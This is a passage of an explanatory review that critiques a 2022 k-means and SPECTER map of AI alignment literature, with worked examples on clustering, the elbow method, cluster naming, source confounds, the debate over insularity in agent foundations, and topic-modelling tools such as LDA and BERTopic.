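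Changing the model can alter a map considerably even if the rest of the method stays the same. Cohan and colleagues plotted the same random set of papers with t-SNE, once using SciBERT's vectors and once using SPECTER's, and ran the same clustering algorithm on both plots. Homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains papers from only one subject, was 0.19 with SciBERT and 0.41 with SPECTER.

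Kirchner and colleagues redrew their map after adding the papers their classifier had found, and reported that the cluster structure held. This barely tests whether the clusters depend on the choice of embedding model, because they used SPECTER both times. The classifier had also selected papers that resembled those already in the collection, so the new papers were likely to appear near the old ones on the map.

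I suspect a newer model would keep the broad regions, since titles alone were nearly enough for SPECTER to sort papers by subject, but would move many documents near the borders. An analyst could test this before drawing the map by counting how many of each document's 250 nearest neighbours under SPECTER are also among its 250 nearest under the newer model. With about 3,200 documents, chance alone would give an overlap of about 20.

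## Dividing the literature into five clusters and naming them

Kirchner and colleagues divided their documents into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into as many groups as the analyst chooses. Each group has its own colour on their map, and the team then had to name them.

### How k-means works

k-means gives each cluster a centre, which is a list of 768 numbers like the embedding of a document. It looks for centres that make the following total as small as possible:

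*J* = Σ |*x* − *c*(*x*)|².

Here *x* is a document's embedding, *c*(*x*) is the closest centre, and the sum runs over all documents. Because the distances are squared, a document twice as far from its centre adds four times as much to *J*.

Finding the best centres for thousands of documents would take too long, so the standard method starts from a guess, often *k* randomly chosen documents. It then alternates between assigning each document to the closest centre and moving each centre to the average of its documents. Schubert (2022) notes in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that neither step can increase *J*. Since there are finitely many ways to assign the documents, the process eventually stops.

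Suppose each document is a single number, the six documents are 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. Only the number 1 is closest to the first centre, so the other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 7. *J* is now 70. In the next round, 2 and 3 are closer to 1 than to 7, so they join the first cluster. The centres move to 2 and 10, *J* falls to 4, and further steps change nothing.

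K-means can reach a poor answer if its starting centres are badly placed. For example, we can add 17, 18 and 19 to the list and look for three clusters. If the centres start at 1, 9 and 17, the algorithm finds the three obvious groups, with a *J* of 6. If they start at 1, 2 and 10, it stops with 1 alone, 2 and 3 together, and the other six numbers in one cluster, with a *J* of 100.5. Analysts therefore run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest *J*. Kirchner and colleagues reported that their clusters were robust across repeated runs.

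### Clusters in 768 dimensions

The team announced its results in a forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. One reader assumed that the team had clustered the dots on the two-dimensional map. One of the researchers corrected this, pointing out that the clusters on the plot overlap slightly. If the team had run k-means on the map, a straight line would separate any two clusters.

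The same reader recalled an argument for using one dimension fewer than the number of clusters. The reason is that, for two centres *a* and *b*,

|*x* − *a*|² − |*x* − *b*|² = 2*x* · (*b* − *a*) + |*a*|² − |*b*|².

The right-hand side depends on the document only through its position along the direction from *a* to *b*. The directions between five centres include at most four independent ones, so once the centres are fixed, four numbers per document are enough to determine its cluster. A flat map can show only two, so some overlap between clusters is expected.

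k-means also tends to divide large, spread-out groups, even when the data contain a clearer gap elsewhere. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 10, plus 13 and 14. The only gap is between 10 and 13, but splitting there gives a *J* of 110.5. Splitting between 6 and 7 gives 66.8, so the best solution with two clusters puts 7, 8, 9 and 10 together with 13 and 14. In the same way, a small, distinct subfield could end up in a cluster with documents from the edge of a larger one. The reader suggested trying a Gaussian mixture model, which lets groups differ in size and shape. That would help with this problem, but such a model has many more quantities to estimate, which is difficult with 768 dimensions and about 3,200 documents.

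### Why five clusters?

The analyst has to choose *k* and can't do so by minimising *J*, because adding clusters always lowers *J* until every document has its own centre. Kirchner and colleagues used the elbow method. They plotted *J* for values of *k* up to about 20 and chose the point where the curve bends, after which adding clusters lowers *J* only slightly.

The table below gives the lowest possible *J* for two sets of six numbers.

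| Number of clusters | *J* for 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 | *J* for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With one cluster, the centre of the first set is 6, and the squared distances from it are 25, 16, 9, 9, 16 and 25, which add up to 100. With two clusters, the centres are 2 and 10, and *J* drops to 4. For the second set, *J* also drops steeply and then only slightly, so an analyst looking for a bend would choose two clusters for both sets. But only the first set has groups. The second is evenly spaced, and its curve bends because dividing evenly spaced points into *k* equal parts reduces *J* to roughly 1/*k*² of its original value.

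Schubert found the same problem in larger artificial datasets. The curves for three well-separated groups, for evenly scattered points and for a single bell-shaped cloud all looked alike. He also tested programs that look for the elbow automatically. One of them, Kneedle, found four or five clusters in the evenly scattered points and four or six in the single cloud, depending on how many values of *k* he included. An elbow at five might therefore appear even in data with no clusters.

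The two axes of the plot also measure different things, so there is no natural scale for judging the angle of the bend. Stretching an axis or extending the plot from 20 clusters to 50 can move the apparent elbow. Schubert adds that Thorndike, who is usually credited with the method, doubted that his own curves strongly supported any particular number of clusters.

The curve is even harder to read when the data have many dimensions. Schubert cites a rule that *J* for evenly spread data falls in proportion to 1/*k*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. Under this rule, five clusters would leave 4% of the one-cluster *J* in one dimension, 20% in two dimensions and 85% in twenty. To judge whether a drop is large, analysts therefore need to compare it with the drop for data that are similarly spread out but have no groups.

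Schubert recommends other measures, such as the variance ratio criterion, which for *n* documents is

((*J*₁ − *J*ₖ) / (*k* − 1)) / (*J*ₖ / (*n* − *k*)).

The variance ratio criterion compares how much the clusters reduce *J* with how much of it remains, and it penalizes extra clusters. For 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, it is 96 with two clusters and 58.5 with three, so it favours two. For six evenly spaced numbers, the scores are 13.5 with two clusters and 16 with three, so it favours three even though there are no groups. But 16 is far below 96, so an analyst who looked at the size of the score would notice a problem. In Schubert's tests, a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion found the right number of clusters in every dataset, including those with only one.

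Even a good measure may not point to a single best number of clusters. One of Schubert's datasets had 25 small groups, some of them close together. Eight clusters captured the broad arrangement and 25 captured the finest detail, and he thought both could be useful. Five clusters may also be just one of several reasonable levels of detail for alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged, with reference to their elbow plot, that the number was partly subjective.

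### The five clusters

The team gave the clusters one set of names in the main text and a slightly different set in a supplementary figure.

| Name in the main text | Name in the supplementary figure | Documents | Authors with the most documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Reinforcement learning | 567 | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29), S. Russell (23), S. Armstrong (22) |
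| Alignment foundations | Agent foundations | 988 | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94), J. Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
| Tool alignment | Language modeling | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14), P. Christiano (13), P. Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | AI governance | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11), J. Clark (10), S. Armstrong (9) |
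| Value alignment | Value learning | 670 | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29), R. Ngo (25), R. Shah (25) |

Kirchner and colleagues defined agent alignment as work on AI systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement learning. Tool alignment is about systems that turn an input into an output, with large language models as the main example. Alignment foundations is the search for clear, formal concepts for the whole field. Value alignment is about finding out what people prefer and keeping AI systems from acting against it. AI governance covers the political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI.

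Alignment foundations is the largest cluster, with 31% of the documents, and AI governance is the smallest, with 12%. These shares would probably be different if the team had included more papers or reports.

### How the clusters got their names

The team named each cluster based on the research its most prolific authors usually do. According to the forum post, they also skimmed articles from each cluster. They then checked the names against word clouds, which show a cluster's most common words, with more frequent words in larger type.

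The author lists show that different people dominate different clusters. SPECTER did not receive the authors' names, so the division probably reflects some real difference in what they write about or how they write. The lists are less helpful for naming the clusters, because Stuart Armstrong appears in four of the five, with 239 documents in all. In tool alignment, the five most frequent authors wrote at most 75 of the 593 documents, so the other seven-eighths could be quite different from their work.

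The word clouds come from the same texts that the team clustered, so they can show that a name suits a cluster but not that its documents belong together. They also include common words whether or not those words are typical of one cluster in particular. "Value", for example, appears in all five clouds, and it can mean something people care about, the expected future reward in reinforcement learning, or a number.

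The word clouds omit eleven words that were very common in every cluster, including "human", "model" and "agent". This makes the clouds easier to read, but it also removes "agent", which the main text uses to distinguish agent alignment from tool alignment. The plural "agents" still appears in the clouds for agent alignment, alignment foundations and value alignment.

The first cluster has two names, "reinforcement learning", which is a training method, and "agent alignment", which is a problem that researchers are trying to solve. A paper on teaching a robot to grasp objects from fewer examples fits "reinforcement learning" better. The cluster's common words include "robot", "policy" and "demonstration", and its two most frequent authors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, are best known for work on robots and reinforcement learning. "Reinforcement learning" is therefore the safer name, although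 "agent alignment" better explains why the papers are in the collection.

The supplementary figure's name for the third cluster, "language modeling", may be too narrow. The cluster's common words include "GPT" and "language" but also "image", "classifier" and "robustness", so it probably contains papers on image recognition. The name "tool alignment" covers those papers, but it also suggests that the systems do not act on their own. That would mislead readers of a newer map, because developers have since built language models into agents that browse the web and run programs.

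Some research fits more than one cluster name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers use the method that defines the first cluster to train a language model, which is the main example of the third, to follow people's preferences, which are the subject of the fifth. Because k-means puts each paper on this technique into only one cluster, according to its wording, a reader who relies on the names could look in the wrong cluster.

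Kirchner and colleagues reasonably called their cluster names "putative". A better test would be to ask people to sort a random sample of documents using the five definitions, without seeing the cluster numbers. If they sorted at random, but in proportion to the size of each cluster, they would agree with k-means about 22% of the time. Agreement of 80% would mean that the definitions describe the clusters well, while 40% would mean that the names describe little more than a typical document in each cluster.

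### How a later review used the clusters

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on making AI beneficial by 2050. An appendix on alignment lists the five clusters and gives "representative work" for all of them except governance, which the review covers elsewhere.

They chose the examples themselves. At least four appeared between July and November 2022, after Kirchner and colleagues published their map in June, so those four cannot have been among the clustered documents. The review lists one of them, an August 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues about how to recognize an agent, under foundational work. Nobody had measured how close that paper was to the centre of any cluster.

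The review also lists one paper on adversarial training, which means training a model on examples chosen to make it fail, under both agent alignment and tool alignment. k-means could not have done this because it assigns each paper to only one cluster. The review lists a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues under value alignment, although its title contains "agent alignment". That is reasonable because the paper is about learning what users want, but putting it in the first cluster would have been equally reasonable.

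Leech and colleagues also changed some of the definitions. They added "empirical" to the one for agent alignment and listed interpretability under tool alignment, although the 2022 definition did not mention it. In effect, they turned the clusters into categories and sorted the literature into them by hand. This is a sensible way to organize a review, and their list may be more useful to a newcomer than the cluster numbers. But it isn't independent evidence that the five clusters exist, because they started with the names and looked for papers to match.

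### Is the map unbiased?

In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues softened "unbiased" to "(comparatively) unbiased" and listed some remaining biases, such as formatting differences between papers and posts. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but the list leaves out most of their decisions.

The researchers chose the texts, the embedding model, the number of clusters, the words to leave out of the word clouds and the name of each cluster. The algorithm only assigned each document to a cluster centre.

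They also tried several clustering algorithms before settling on k-means, partly because its results were easy to interpret. This is normal practice, but researchers who compare several results may favour the one that looks most like the field they already know. If so, their finding that the clusters mirror known structures in the field would be less impressive.

Leech and colleagues limited this in a separate analysis of AI conference workshops by running BERTopic once, with its default settings, and publishing the result. This kept them from choosing the most appealing of several maps. They still deleted topics they considered spurious and named the rest, and the default settings were also somebody's choice. They warned that clustering "is not a well-defined problem" and that a dataset allows many solutions.

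The map is better described as "descriptive, not prescriptive" than as "unbiased". The team did not decide in advance which problems mattered most or that governance should have its own category, whereas someone who draws a taxonomy by hand usually starts from a view of what the field is for. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, arranges the literature around a cycle in which developers train systems and then check and govern them. Its chapter on learning from feedback includes both cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works out a person's goals while helping them, and weak-to-strong generalization. Both topics concern how a system learns from people, but clustering by wording would probably separate them, because papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning share vocabulary with other reinforcement learning papers, and papers on weak-to-strong generalization share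 it with other language model papers.

The clustering has a clear advantage over a survey like *AI Alignment* because it assigns every document to a cluster. The survey's main chapters cover feedback, changing conditions, assurance and governance, and none is devoted to agent foundations, whereas alignment foundations is the largest cluster. The survey's focus on how to train and check real systems may well justify leaving this work out, and the cluster is large partly because the corpus contains so many forum posts. Still, a newcomer who read only the survey might not learn that hundreds of posts on the subject existed.

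Clustering also shows how many papers each cluster contains, and anyone can apply the same rule to new documents. A taxonomy lists subjects, but someone has to sort the papers to find out how much has been written about each. Sorting thousands by hand is slow, and different people may apply the categories differently.

A taxonomy has the advantage that its author can explain why two papers belong together and can put a paper in two places, so taxonomies and clustering work best side by side. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* used both on 281 papers about making AI behaviour socially desirable, and its annotators' labels broadly agreed with the ten topics that software found in the abstracts. Where they differed, it was often because papers used the same word in different senses or left out a key term, which neither the labels nor the topics would have revealed alone.

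Kirchner and colleagues offered their map as a baseline for comparison with hand-drawn overviews of the field, and hoped that differences would help funders find neglected areas. This is reasonable if someone first reads the documents and allows for missing sources, such as governance reports.

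## The gap between agent foundations and machine-learning work

Kirchner and colleagues concluded that alignment foundations, the largest cluster on their map, is critically important but insular and poorly integrated with applied work. In their paper, they called foundations research the historical origin of alignment research and observed that it appears mostly on the Alignment Forum, where a few people write a disproportionate share of it. They went further in the forum post announcing the results, writing that the cluster holds most of the field's seminal work but has little connection with agent alignment and tool alignment, the two clusters they considered applied.

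The map compares only titles and abstracts (or opening paragraphs), so it can't directly show whether researchers are insular, which depends on whom they read, cite and work with. Two groups may follow each other's work closely and still write about different things. Their wording may also differ for reasons largely unrelated to subject, such as venue, format, date or the habits of a few prolific authors.

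### How much a few authors write

To compare output per author, Kirchner and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each cluster:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of articles by researcher *i*, *n* is the number of researchers and *x̄* is their average output. The coefficient is 0 if everyone writes the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person out of many writes them all. Suppose four researchers write 1, 1, 1 and 5 articles. The average is 2, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 24, and *G* is 24/64, or 0.375.

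Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five clusters. The team plotted the coefficients without giving their values, but its table of the most frequent authors allows a rough check.

| Cluster | Documents | Sum of the top five authors' counts | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 165 | 25% |
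| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 75 | 13% |

These shares are upper limits because a co-authored article counts once for each of its authors. If two of the top five wrote a post together, it adds two to the 444 but only one to the 988. The overcount is probably small in foundations, since most forum posts have a single author, and larger in agent alignment, where papers usually have several. Correcting the overcount would probably make foundations stand out more.

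The Gini coefficient depends on co-authorship practices. Some arXiv papers in the dataset have more than 60 authors. If 60 newcomers publish one joint paper in the four-person example, the coefficient falls from 0.375 to about 0.06, even though the original four have written the same amount. On the forum, some joint posts probably list only one author, because not all users could add co-authors until 2019.

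Forum customs can't fully explain why a small group writes an unusually large share of foundations research, though. AI governance and value alignment also appear mostly on the forum, but their top five authors account for at most 18% and 25% of the research, respectively.

### Place of publication and format

Foundations texts are mostly posts, while agent alignment and tool alignment texts are mostly papers. The border between theory and applied work on the map therefore roughly matches the border between posts and papers, and an embedding model may be separating the texts by subject or by document type.

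In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) showed how this happens with k-means, the algorithm that produced the five alignment clusters. They pooled 5,000 summaries of US congressional bills with 5,000 tweets by senators and divided them into 25 clusters. Some clusters consisted mostly of bills and others mostly of tweets, even though both sources discussed subjects such as immigration.

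The reason is that an embedding mixes subject and source. In a simplified version of their model, each embedding is the sum of a subject part *s* and a source part *p*. The similarity of two documents is then

(*s*₁ + *p*₁) · (*s*₂ + *p*₂) = *s*₁ · *s*₂ + *s*₁ · *p*₂ + *p*₁ · *s*₂ + *p*₁ · *p*₂.

Only the first term measures similarity of subject. Two posts on unrelated subjects may still look alike because of the last term.

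Fan and colleagues then removed the source part of the embeddings with linear erasure. This method changes the embeddings as little as possible while giving every source the same average embedding, so that no linear classifier can tell the sources apart. They tested it on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders classified under the same 21 policy topics. They measured how well the clusters matched the topics with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. With the embedding model MPNet, the index rose from 0.13 to 0.26. Agreement was still low, but the increase shows that source differences had been hiding much of the subject structure.

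How closely k-means clusters match the sources of documents varies between collections. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, used k-means to guess which documents came from which source, then erased the guessed groups. On Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian, this worked as well as erasing the true language labels, so k-means must have found the languages almost exactly. The guesses were worse on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. A linear classifier could still recover the source with an AUC of 0.70 after the guessed groups were erased, compared with 0.62 after the true labels were erased. Alignment posts and papers are nearly all in English, so they are probably more like the Supreme Court summaries.

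Whether a document is a forum post or an arXiv paper doesn't seem to fully explain its place on the alignment map. Foundations, value alignment and governance are separate clusters, and all three consist mostly of forum posts. The applied clusters, agent alignment and tool alignment, also contain posts. Together they hold 1,160 documents, but the team hand-picked only 707 arXiv papers, so even if every paper were in these two clusters, the other 453 documents would be posts. The number of posts could be as low as 97, because the five clusters hold 356 more documents than the published sources account for, and those might all be arXiv papers.

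Where the theorists published may also be part of their isolation, since some had their own forum before the Alignment Forum opened. If they wrote mainly for one another there, removing all traces of that forum from the embeddings would also remove evidence of the insularity that Kirchner and colleagues wanted to detect.

### Date and writing habits

Age alone is a poor explanation for why the 988 foundations documents form a separate group. The early literature was mostly foundations work, so the contrast between foundations and tool alignment could partly reflect a change in vocabulary between 2016 and 2021. But Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and over 400 by 2022, so most of the foundations documents must be fairly recent.

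The collection is also short of arXiv papers from after 2019, so any recent papers that connected theory with machine learning are probably missing.

Authors' writing habits are harder to rule out, because SPECTER received the papers' prose, though not the authors' names. The common words in the foundations cluster include subject terms such as "decision theory", "counterfactual" and "utility function", but also "suppose", "thus" and "theorem", which indicate a way of arguing. If five people write up to 45% of a cluster, their preferred phrasing may be part of the reason its papers are grouped together.

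Stuart Armstrong's documents are evidence that the foundations cluster doesn't only reflect its authors' personal styles. The embedding placed 85 of his 239 listed documents in other clusters, so it separated his texts by something other than his style. Even without him, the foundations cluster is concentrated among a few authors. The other four leading authors account for up to 290 of the remaining 834 documents, or 35%, a larger share than the top five authors have in any other cluster.

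### Is there a sharp divide?

The "fluent" transition between forum posts and arXiv papers is evidence against a sharp divide between the two sources, but weaker evidence against a gap between agent foundations and machine-learning work. The two sources could meet in value alignment, for example, where many posts discuss learning from human feedback, while the foundations posts remain far from the arXiv papers.

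The team later added papers its classifier had found and redrew the map. It reported in the forum post that these papers appeared to fill some of the gaps between alignment foundations and agent alignment, but it mentioned no such effect between foundations and tool alignment.

Many of the added papers are probably not alignment research, since they came from cs.AI, an arXiv category that includes general work on planning, logic and games. A paper on how several players should choose their moves shares words with both decision theory and reinforcement learning, so it could land between the two groups even if no alignment researcher had read it. If the added papers are alignment research, though, the original gap was partly due to papers missing from the collection. Reading a sample of the papers in the gap would show whether they are alignment research.

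The redrawn map can't show how wide the gap is, because UMAP does not reliably preserve large distances. The team did not publish the distances between the cluster centres in the original 768 dimensions, which would be a better measure. It also did not rerun k-means with the added papers. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the clusters might change, one of the researchers replied that they might look slightly different.

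### Tests that could separate the explanations

Kirchner and colleagues reported none of the following tests, although their dataset contains most of what an analyst would need.

The most useful test is to cluster the forum posts alone, since they share a source and have roughly the same format. If foundations posts still formed a group apart from posts about reinforcement learning and language models, the reason would have to be subject or authorship. Clustering the arXiv papers alone would show whether theoretical papers form a group there too, though there may be too few of them.

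Existing maps of single sources don't settle whether agent foundations and machine-learning work form separate clusters. *Interactive exploration of LessWrong and other large collections of documents* presents separate cluster trees for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but both sites cover far more than alignment. *New tool for exploring EA Forum, LessWrong and Alignment Forum* describes a program that repeatedly splits each forum into two topics. One split put the tags "Embedded Agency" (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and "Machine Learning" on the same side, with 1,446 posts. The other side had 118 posts with tags such as "Inner Alignment" and "Neuroscience". This suggests that the divide between theory and machine learning was not the strongest one among those posts, but the program may separate the two in later splits. Among peer-reviewed papers,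 *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found four groups of terms, none of them about agent foundations.

To control for date, an analyst could compare foundations texts only with applied texts from the same year and check whether the distance between them is as large as in the full collection. To limit the influence of prolific authors, the analyst could randomly draw at most ten documents per person and repeat the clustering many times. Having a language model rewrite every text as a plain abstract would hide more of the style, but might also blur technical distinctions.

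Embedding full texts would show whether the gap depends on how posts begin. A post that opens with a puzzle about two copies of an agent may not discuss trained models until halfway through, and the 2022 map would not reflect that. This test works best within a single source, where posts share the same layout.

The dataset records where each document came from, so linear erasure could be used to remove the effect of source, but here it could also remove real differences in subject. The method's advantages are clearest when source and subject are unrelated, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may distort similarities when they are related. If all foundations texts were posts and all applied texts were papers, erasing the source would make the two groups' averages identical, whether they had differed in format or in subject. A gap that remained after erasure would therefore be strong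 evidence of a real difference in subject, but if the gap disappeared, that would be only weak evidence that there was no such difference.

### A fault or a division of labour?

Many people in the field would accept that the separation is real, since theorists say openly that they work differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish its original agenda from the advanced machine learning agenda it published in 2016. Researchers disagree, however, about whether the separation does any harm.

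*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the gap between theory and machine-learning work as a fault. It estimates that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and criticizes many of them for doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". With so few researchers, work that never reaches real systems would be a serious loss.

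Altair, who works on agent foundations, defends the separation as a division of labour. He says AI safety needs many people doing different jobs, and that his is one of them. He thinks today's models do not display the powerful agency he wants to understand, so experiments on them would not answer his questions. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without relying on experiments.

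A commenter on Altair's post rejects this, pointing out that people and current AI models are both at least partly agents and asking why anyone should trust a theory of agency that doesn't address either. The commenter also thinks the comparison with computation is selective, because people have failed to find neat formal definitions for many other intuitive ideas. Another reader replies that thought experiments have produced much of science's basic vocabulary, and that most experiments are forgotten too.

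The critic has the better argument about evidence. A general theory of agents should make some prediction about existing agents, and even a rough one would help show whether the theory's definitions are useful. But theorists could answer this objection by testing their theories, without adopting the vocabulary or publishing habits of machine-learning researchers, in which case the gap on the map would remain.

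In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a 2023 dialogue between three researchers, one hoped for close exchange between agent foundations and applied work such as interpretability. Another proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior academics in other fields, who might have useful expertise without knowing it. The third argued that small groups often build up deep knowledge over many years that outsiders can't easily follow. On that view, some insularity is normal and doesn't show that a group is failing.

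Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how close the contact should be. One compared agent foundations to climate science, where researchers may hope to reduce the harm from climate change but spend their time trying to understand the climate. This reader wanted constant communication with alignment research but didn't want to require that every result apply to it. Another feared that too much attention to specific alignment problems would make everyone think alike before the basic concepts were clear.

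How isolated the field looks also depends on how it is defined. The researchers in the dialogue used "agent foundations" to cover more than the older work in decision theory and logic. Leech and colleagues likewise counted research on causal incentives (what a training process rewards a system for doing) as foundational. Under a definition this broad, some papers about trained systems would count as foundations work, even if an algorithm that groups texts by wording put them with machine learning.

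The older publishing habits persist alongside these connections. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, an organizer of an agent foundations fellowship says fellows are encouraged to publish their work as LessWrong posts. In the same thread, one fellow introduced himself with a project that extends results from an arXiv paper on which agents must contain a model of the world. A map that included only his post would show it as another forum document, although the research it builds on came from the machine-learning side of the supposed gap.

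## Topic models and term maps built from words

Topic models and term maps show the vocabulary behind each group of texts. The embeddings behind the 2022 map don't show which words caused the foundations texts to be grouped together. To find the words behind such groups, researchers who study the AI literature mostly use latent Dirichlet allocation, VOSviewer and BERTopic.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

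Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. It assumes that an author produces every word in two steps, first picking a topic according to the document's mixture and then picking a word according to that topic's probabilities. The chance that a word in document *d* is *w* is then

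P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ *θ*(*d*, *k*) *φ*(*k*, *w*),

where *θ*(*d*, *k*) is the share of topic *k* in the document and *φ*(*k*, *w*) is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose a paper on training a chatbot is 60% about human feedback and 40% about language models, and that "human" makes up 5% of the words in the first topic and 1% in the second. LDA then expects "human" to make up 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034, or 3.4%, of the paper's words.

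Real authors don't write this way, but the assumption lets software start from the word counts and search for topics and mixtures that make those counts probable. The Dirichlet in the name is a probability distribution over mixtures. The analyst can set it so that most documents draw on only a few topics, and also chooses the number of topics, as with k-means.

LDA treats each paper as a mixture of topics, which suits research that spans several areas. For example, if a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback fits three alignment clusters, LDA could divide it among them. A word can also belong to several topics. "Value" could be probable both in a topic with "policy" and "state" and in one with "moral" and "norm".

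LDA ignores word order, however, so it treats "the robot corrects the human" and "the human corrects the robot" as the same text. It also has no built-in information about word meanings, so it can connect "ratings" with "feedback" only if they tend to occur with the same words in the corpus. Abstracts are short, so their topic mixtures are hard to estimate.

### Term maps

VOSviewer, a program from the Leiden centre CWTS, can map terms instead of documents. It links two terms if they appear in the same title or abstract, and the link grows stronger with each further document they share. With binary counting, each shared document adds one to the link's strength, however often it repeats the terms. The program places strongly linked terms near each other and sorts the terms into clusters.

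Raw counts of shared abstracts would favour common words. Suppose that, in 1,000 abstracts, "reward" appears in 100, "human" in 400 and "policy" in 80, and that "reward" shares 40 abstracts with each of the other two. If the words occurred independently, "reward" and "human" would share 100 × 400 / 1,000 = 40 abstracts, while "reward" and "policy" would share only 8. The first pair appears together no more often than chance predicts, and the second appears together five times as often as chance predicts. By default, VOSviewer makes a similar correction, based on the total strength of each term's links.

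A term map doesn't show how many papers a subject has, because its clusters consist of words and one abstract usually contains terms from several clusters. The method is still popular for surveys of AI safety. For example, *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) applied it to literature from 1995 to June 2025 in the publication database Scopus.

### BERTopic and density clustering

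*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) combines embeddings with word lists. It embeds each document with Sentence-BERT, reduces the embeddings with UMAP, clusters the result with the HDBSCAN algorithm, and then finds the words typical of each cluster. Grootendorst reduced the dimensions before clustering because, with many dimensions, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. But UMAP's distortions can then change the clusters, whereas on the 2022 alignment map they affected only the picture.

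HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. A simple density rule might let a number belong to a group only if at least two others lie within a distance of 2. Applied to 10, 11, 12, 50, 90, 91 and 92, this rule gives two groups of three and leaves out 50. K-means with two clusters must assign every number to a cluster. Since 50 is 39 away from 11 and 41 away from 91, it joins the lower group and moves that group's centre from 11 to 20.75. HDBSCAN in effect applies a density rule at every distance, from strict to loose, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range. Each group also needs a minimum number of documents, which is ten by default in BERTopic.

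A document can therefore go unassigned because it lies in a sparse region between subjects, or because it belongs to a tight group that is too small. Grootendorst considers leaving such documents out an advantage, since forcing unrelated documents into a cluster would muddle the cluster's typical words. But in a map of alignment research, a paper that connects decision theory with trained models is likely to lie in a sparse region, and a list of topics that omits such papers would make the two subjects look further apart than they are.

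### How BERTopic chooses the typical words

BERTopic joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a weight, called class-based tf-idf:

*W*(*t*, *c*) = tf(*t*, *c*) · log(1 + *A* / tf(*t*)).

Here tf(*t*, *c*) is how often term *t* occurs in cluster *c*, tf(*t*) is how often it occurs across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor is larger for words that are frequent in the cluster, and the logarithm is larger for words that are rare overall.

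Suppose there are three clusters of 1,000 words each, so that *A* is 1,000, and one of them is about decision theory. With natural logarithms, three of its words get these weights:

| Word | Count in the decision-theory cluster | Count in all clusters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "counterfactual" | 15 | 15 | 63.2 |
| "agent" | 20 | 60 | 57.4 |
| "the" | 60 | 180 | 112.8 |

"Counterfactual" ranks above "agent", although it is less frequent in the cluster, because it never occurs in the other clusters. But "the" ranks above both. Ordinary tf-idf gives a weight of zero to a word that occurs in every document, whereas the logarithm here always stays above zero, so analysts usually delete such words beforehand. BERTopic's documentation also lists an option that reduces the influence of frequent words by taking the square root of the counts. This would put "counterfactual" first, with 16.3 against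 14.6 for "the".

In the word clouds for the five alignment clusters, class-based tf-idf would have lowered the rank of "value" wherever it was not especially frequent.

The formula can also show how a topic's vocabulary changes over time. The analyst counts a cluster's words separately for each period and multiplies the counts by the same logarithm. Grootendorst's example is a topic about cars, in which "Tesla" might stand out in 2020 but not in 1990. A topic on reward learning might similarly shift from "demonstration" to "preference". BERTopic forms the clusters once, from all years together, so this method can show changes in a topic's words but not one topic splitting into two.

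Grootendorst compared BERTopic with LDA on coherence, which measures whether a topic's top words tend to occur together and runs from −1 to 1. BERTopic scored 0.166 and LDA 0.058 on newsgroup texts, and 0.167 and 0.014 on BBC news articles. He ran LDA only with its default settings. He also cites research suggesting that coherence may not match human judgement for newer models like his, so the scores are weak evidence that a person would find BERTopic's topics clearer.

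### A map of AI safety and AI ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, applied VOSviewer and BERTopic to 3,550 papers to find problems that AI safety shares with AI ethics. AI ethics covers issues such as fairness, accountability and harm to people affected by AI systems.

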